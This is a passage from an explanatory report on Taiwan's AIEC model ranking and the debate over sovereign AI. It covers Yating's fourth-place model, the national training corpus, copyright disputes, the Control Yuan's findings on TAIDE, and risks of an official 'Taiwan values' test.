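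The link between model size and power use is less straightforward, because many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time, so it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all of them. 潘 reported that Yating claims energy savings of up to 94% compared with large models, but only under particular test conditions. The savings in ordinary use could be much smaller.

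Little is known about how Yating made the model. The company says it focused on Traditional Chinese and the Taiwanese context, and trained the model further for medicine and financial regulation. 潘 does not name a base model. Few companies of Yating's size train a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, and several open-weight models of about that size were available, including Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion. The model's size is not enough to tell which of these Yating used, if any.

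If the base model already did well on AIEC's questions, Yating's own training may have contributed little to its rank. If the base model did badly on Taiwan values and Yating's version did well, that training made a large difference, and other developers would want to know how. AIEC could tell which is true by testing both models on the same questions, as TAIDE's developers did with Llama 2.

In March 2025, Hon Hai's research institute announced FoxBrain, a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. The institute trained it on 98 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, using 120 H100 chips for about four weeks. The Hon Hai model in AIEC's top twenty may be FoxBrain or a successor. If it is FoxBrain, a model less than half its size beat it, which would suggest that the base model and training data mattered more than parameter count.

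A smaller model can do well on this test because it covers only secondary-school history, geography and civics. Smaller models generally store fewer facts, but these subjects are a tiny part of what a trillion-parameter model has learned, and a Taiwanese developer can devote much of its training to them. Many large models may also be close to full marks on questions written for 18-year-olds, which would leave them little room to outscore smaller ones.

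Fourth place is therefore good evidence that Yating's model can answer questions about Taiwan, but only weak evidence of its other abilities. AIEC did not ask the models to write software, prove theorems or complete long multi-step tasks, where the largest models tend to have their greatest advantage. According to 邱, representatives of Yating, APMIC, Hon Hai and a fourth firm agreed at the September press conference that Taiwanese developers need not compete with the international models on every general ability. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, had made a similar argument in a 2025 article by 趙 for 波新聞, saying that a bank needs a well-trained and cautious model that can help its staff, not one that can gossip.

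Those companies had submitted their models to AIEC, and they said that outside tests showed them where to improve. This is a sensible use of the tests, but it can make later rankings harder to interpret. A developer whose model scores poorly on values can raise the next score by adding training examples on that subject, even if the model gets no better at anything AIEC doesn't test. OpenAI and Google sell their models worldwide, so they have much less reason to adjust them for a ranking in one small market.

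### Newer models since September

The September ranking appears to be AIEC's latest, and its leading models already have successors. IT之家 reported that versions of Google's Gemini 4 held the top three places in Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November, led by Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max entered a separate list, for models that carry out tasks, at number 18.

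AIEC's September list contains none of these models. A company that wants to use Gemini 4 in Taiwan can't assume it would rank third, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, because a new model may have different training data and may answer political questions differently. The new models could also push Yating's model down the next list, even if it performs as well as before.

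## The debate over sovereign AI in Taiwan

Lin Yi-ching, the digital minister, presented the September ranking as part of a case for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run under its own law and shape with its own data and viewpoint. According to the press release that 邱 carried, Lin wants sovereign AI because a model is subject to the law of the country where its servers are located and usually reflects the outlook and ideology of the country that trained it.

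### The minister's case

These reasons call for different remedies. A hospital in Taipei that downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on its own machines keeps its patient records under Taiwanese law, but the model may still describe Taiwan as Beijing does. A Taiwanese model running in an American data centre may avoid that problem, but it exposes the records to American law. Even data stored in Taiwan may be exposed if an American company holds it, because the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

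AIEC's ranking covers only the outlook of models, and the results only partly fit Lin's claim, since three American models came first. An American outlook probably does little to lower a model's score on the values questions, which are made up of disagreements with Beijing, but it could still cause problems that those questions won't detect. Chien Lee-feng, who used to run Google's Taiwan office, told government meetings in 2023 and 2024 that English-language content influences ChatGPT's Chinese answers, and that this would Americanise its users without their noticing.

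Lin also sees a business opportunity. 台灣大紀元 reported in *各國尋找美中之外AI夥伴 林宜敬：台灣迎來重大商機* (2026) that the minister said in July that many countries do not want to depend entirely on the United States or China. According to 中央社, Lin thought Taiwan could sell them AI evaluation and software for managing computing power. In September the ministry added that Taiwanese firms could package the software they develop for sovereign AI and help other countries build their own models.

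AIEC's exam questions would be of little use abroad, since a country such as Thailand has no need for a test of Taiwanese civics. Taiwan could instead sell the software that runs and marks the tests, along with its experience in choosing questions. It would compete with Singapore, whose government supports SEA-LION, a family of open models for South-East Asian languages.

The specialised models that Lin hopes to export need different tests in Taiwan. A bank choosing a chatbot, for example, would learn more from questions about Taiwan's banking rules than about classical literature. 中央社 reported that in June 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai chose education, medicine, finance and justice as the first fields for sovereign AI, and said that it should be based on local data and free, democratic values. AIEC plans to test models in the same fields, with content from the responsible ministries.

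Ministries know their own rules best, but they are also parties to disputes about them. If a taxpayer challenges a penalty, for example, the court may read the law differently from the finance ministry. A test that treated the ministry's reading as correct would reward models for siding with the government. AIEC could reduce this risk by basing its answer key on statutes and final court judgments.

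### What Taiwan should own

The copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin gives the strictest definition of sovereign AI. In *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能* (2025), Chang says a country should not have to rely on foreigners for key technology, training, algorithms, operation or data. TAIDE would not meet this definition, because its developers started from models by Meta and Google.

Others want a Taiwanese model without going that far. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2024 that building one "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". He has a commercial interest, since a country that trains its own model will probably buy Nvidia's chips. Domino Theory's *Is Sovereign AI Anti-Democratic or the Key to Securing Taiwan's Democracy* reports that Lee Yuh-jye, who initiated TAIDE, agreed with Huang. Tsai Tzong-han, who led TAIDE's model group, told the 台灣事實查核中心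 that Taiwan would lose the ability to develop AI if it relied on foreign models for long.

Adapting an open-weight model preserves some of that ability, but it may not remove the model's original outlook. Hou Yi-hsiu, then secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation and now a deputy digital minister, compared the process to teaching a foreign student who never loses the accent.

The main argument for adapting an existing model instead of training one from scratch is cost. In May 2025 a deputy digital minister said the NSTC had set aside NT$40 million, about US$1.3 million, for a home-grown system (TVBS News, *Taiwan allocates NT$40M for sovereign AI development*, 2025). Meta used about 1.46 million H100 GPU-hours to train the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has eight billion parameters. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $3.7 million, nearly three times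 the NSTC's sum, excluding staff. Hon Hai's adaptation of a larger Llama model took about 80,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $200,000 at the same price.

Tai Hao-chun, an associate professor at Shih Hsin University, argues that Taiwan doesn't need to own every layer of its AI, from chips to models. At a forum in August 2026, Tai proposed "controlled interdependence", in which the country keeps key controls, alternative suppliers and the power to decide for itself. Newtalk's *AI 主權非「全都自己來」 臺灣以關鍵自主打造韌性生態鏈* (2026) reports that Tai recommended speech models, specialised models and a national data platform as well as large language models. Under this approach, a ministry could use a foreign model as long as it had a tested replacement and could move its data.

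Yang Yueh-ping, a law professor at National Taiwan University, warned the same forum that complete self-sufficiency also has risks. If all of Taiwan's AI ran on the island, a natural disaster could disable it. Huang Yen-nan of Academia Sinica pointed out that Taiwan's international connections depend on undersea cables, so a break could cut users off from models that run abroad. Together, these arguments favour keeping some capacity in each place. Building more capacity in Taiwan would take time. Its listed supercomputers had 103.5 petaflops of computing power in November 2024, about half of South Korea's total and a ninth of Japan's.

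Sega Cheng, the chairman of iKala, argues that Taiwan most needs to keep its data and the standards by which it judges models. When everyone is building models, Cheng says, someone has to determine whether they are any good. This would let a Taiwanese bank choose a foreign model by Taiwanese standards. The argument also serves the interests of iKala, which made the TMMLU+ benchmark and sponsored the 數位時代 article in which Cheng makes it. Still, writing a test costs far less than training a leading model, and the test remains useful when a better model comes out.

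However, a test can only help Taiwan choose among existing models. If they all answer a question badly, somebody has to change one of them. The artist Wu Che-yu is trying to do this through a website, Taiwan.md, which publishes articles about Taiwan in the hope that the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will use them as training data. The site had 1,123 articles in October 2026, according to BusinessNext's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026).

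### The Control Yuan's investigation

Taiwan needs text in Traditional Chinese whether it builds models, adapts them or tries to influence foreign ones. The NSTC estimated in December 2024 that Simplified Chinese made up no more than 2% of the training data for OpenAI's models, and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1%.

After Academia Sinica withdrew its model in October 2023, the Control Yuan looked into how well the government was supporting Taiwanese language models. In its April 2025 report, it criticised the cabinet and MODA. TAIDE's developers had obtained only 58 datasets from the public sector, 45 of them general and 13 from government periodicals. Only two, a finance ministry dictionary and a list of tourist attractions in Tainan, were complete on the government's open-data platform. The others were either missing from the platform or available there only as titles, links or partial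 content.

The number of datasets shows how little the platform had helped TAIDE, though not how much text TAIDE had, because one dataset may contain a few pages and another a whole archive. MODA had offered the team about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023, but the team used none of them. The NSTC had not told MODA, which did not know this until the investigation.

MODA replied that the platform existed to list data agencies had already opened, not to collect or process data for a particular user. Agencies keep the files on their own systems, and the platform provides a catalogue and links. The NSTC said that most open government data consists of statistics and lists, which do little to teach a model to write. Both replies help explain why TAIDE got so little use from a platform with more than 50,000 datasets, but neither ministry had taken responsibility for finding suitable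 text.

Copyright was another obstacle. Contractors often own the text on government websites, so an agency may be free to display it but not to license it for training. The Control Yuan found that only four of 186 government sites had waived copyright under the most permissive standard licence. Three belonged to MODA and its agencies, and the fourth to Yunlin County. MODA promised to remind agencies to label any restrictions clearly, but the Control Yuan doubted this would speed up data collection.

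Lin, then a deputy minister, told the investigators in December 2024 that MODA was drafting a law to make it easier to release data and to protect officials who did so from liability. Lin conceded that the law would have no penalties. The Control Yuan concluded that the cabinet would still have to press agencies to take part.

The investigators also questioned whether TAIDE could last. Between its first and second phases, the project went from six full-time engineers to two and from 32 part-time staff to 22. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and the chipmaker TSMC were adopting commercial AI services that they could use without their own hardware. The NSTC answered that TAIDE was not meant to compete with those services and that its training on high-quality Taiwanese text gave it an advantage. There was some demand for TAIDE. In 2024, 22 of 60 companies that used MODA's computing platform chose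 it as the model to adapt.

The National Audit Office had reported similar doubts in May 2023, a month after TAIDE began. Critics thought the project had too little money and computing power, an unclear operating model and far less data than its foreign rivals. In September 2026, Lin said the government did not need to lead the AI industry with large budgets, 台灣大紀元 reported. That leaves more of the cost to companies, which may be unwilling to pay for text or models that also benefit their competitors.

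The Control Yuan also found that two government groups responsible for data policy seemed to have overlapping duties. AIEC and TMMLU+ overlap too, although none of the critics here objects to that. Duplication is less of a problem in testing, because one test may reveal that a developer trained its model to do well on the other.

### The Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus

MODA opened its own collection of text, the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, on 24 December 2025. It came with a standard licence so that developers would not have to do what TAIDE's team had done and negotiate with each agency separately. MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* also describes a link to the open-data platform that brings in text agencies had released earlier.

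| Date | Tokens | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | 0.6 billion | Over 2,000 |
| Late August 2026 | Over 2 billion | About 5,000 |
| Early December 2026 | 6.5 billion | Over 8,000 |

Without the Ministry of Environment's contribution, the corpus would now hold only about 3 billion tokens. For their first release alone, TAIDE's developers used about six times as much text as the whole corpus holds. Developers therefore need other sources too, but they can use the corpus for subjects such as local history, on which the web may have little reliable text.

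By the end of August 2026, 59 individuals and organisations had applied to use the corpus, including the technology companies Syscom and ASUS, according to 三立新聞網's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫 數發部擴增民間內容* (2026). In December three users, Twinkle AI, 應援科技 and APMIC, described their work at a MODA event. Twinkle AI, a developer community, trains small language models on the corpus, and 應援科技 is building a customer-service chatbot for finance. None of them appears to have published a comparison of results with and without the corpus, which would show how much it helps. Hou said at the event that MODA also wanted to work with foreign developers, 報新聞 reported. The corpus might therefore eventually improve models that compete with Taiwan's own.

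In October 2026 only 111 of the collection's 7,161 items, or 1.6%, came from outside government. Lin had asked publishers and e-book companies in September to contribute voluntarily and without payment. Li Bo-feng, who chairs the Open Culture Foundation, told BusinessNext that nobody would respond to such a request. The foundation had helped a small training project get text by offering a one-off fee and limiting use of the text to two years.

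Developers also fear prosecution. In July 2025 a doctoral student at National Taiwan University shared a free collection of Traditional Chinese text that included 140,000 articles from the Central News Agency. The agency filed a criminal complaint. The two sides settled, and the student apologised and took down the whole collection. The agency had earlier asked TAIDE's team for payment, although it belongs to the public sector. ETtoday, a private news site, had offered the team its articles for free.

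Chen Chi-tung, a lawyer, wants the Copyright Act to allow copying for AI training, as the European Union, Japan and Singapore do under various conditions. Wang Jung-wen, chairman of the publisher Yuan-Liou, also wants to remove the threat of criminal charges, but says developers must pay for books. Chang disagrees with changing the law and thinks developers should buy licences instead, with the government setting an example. Chang and Wang both reject free contributions, so MODA could start paying for text before the legal dispute ends. The Intellectual Property Office told the magazine it was still studying whether to change the law, and MODA said copyright was that office's responsibility.

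### Who decides what counts as a Taiwanese view

The case for an official values test is that users can't easily see what shaped a model's answers. 中央社 reported in September 2026 that some legislators' offices already use AI to draft speeches and prepare briefings. In the same article, Ho Cheng-hui, deputy secretary-general of the Taiwan Security Association, warned that Chinese content in a model's data could distort its output. An office can use a test to check for such distortion before choosing a model.

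It can also give the government influence over which political answers count as correct. Audrey Tang, the minister who launched AIEC, recognised this danger and wanted the centre to decide with the whole of society which models fitted society's norms, "instead of government dictating what is acceptable or not". Tang also wanted people to be able to adapt models to their own cultures, pointing out that Taiwan has more than 20 national languages and 16 Indigenous nations. A single score for "Taiwan values" can't show whether a model represents one of those groups badly.

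The head of one legislator's office told the Central News Agency (中央社) that AI could not decide for a society how it wants to live, citing euthanasia, the death penalty and caning. The remark was about the use of AI in politics, not AIEC, but an official answer key on these subjects would be hard to defend. AIEC can leave them out as long as it chooses only questions on which the main parties agree, but that limit is the ministry's choice and a later minister could relax it.

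The way the test works suggests a risk that it will define acceptable opinion, though none of the critics named here has made that accusation. Developers can ignore a low score for now because MODA has not made the test compulsory. But if agencies bought only models with high scores on values, developers who wanted government contracts would train their models to give the approved answers, and might sell the same models to newspapers and schools. Tai pointed out that the European Union is linking its measures of digital sovereignty to government purchasing. Taiwan could do the same for data location and security without including political answers.

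The ranking could also be open to favouritism, because MODA publishes it and would benefit if local models did well. The ministry provides Taiwanese companies with computing power and training text, and hopes to see their software sold abroad. The September results show no sign of crude bias, since American models took the first three places, but the ministry could still help local firms by choosing subjects or weights that suit them. An independent panel could choose both before seeing any scores. AIEC could then release the questions and every model's answers after each round, so that OpenAI or a losing Taiwanese company could check the marking.
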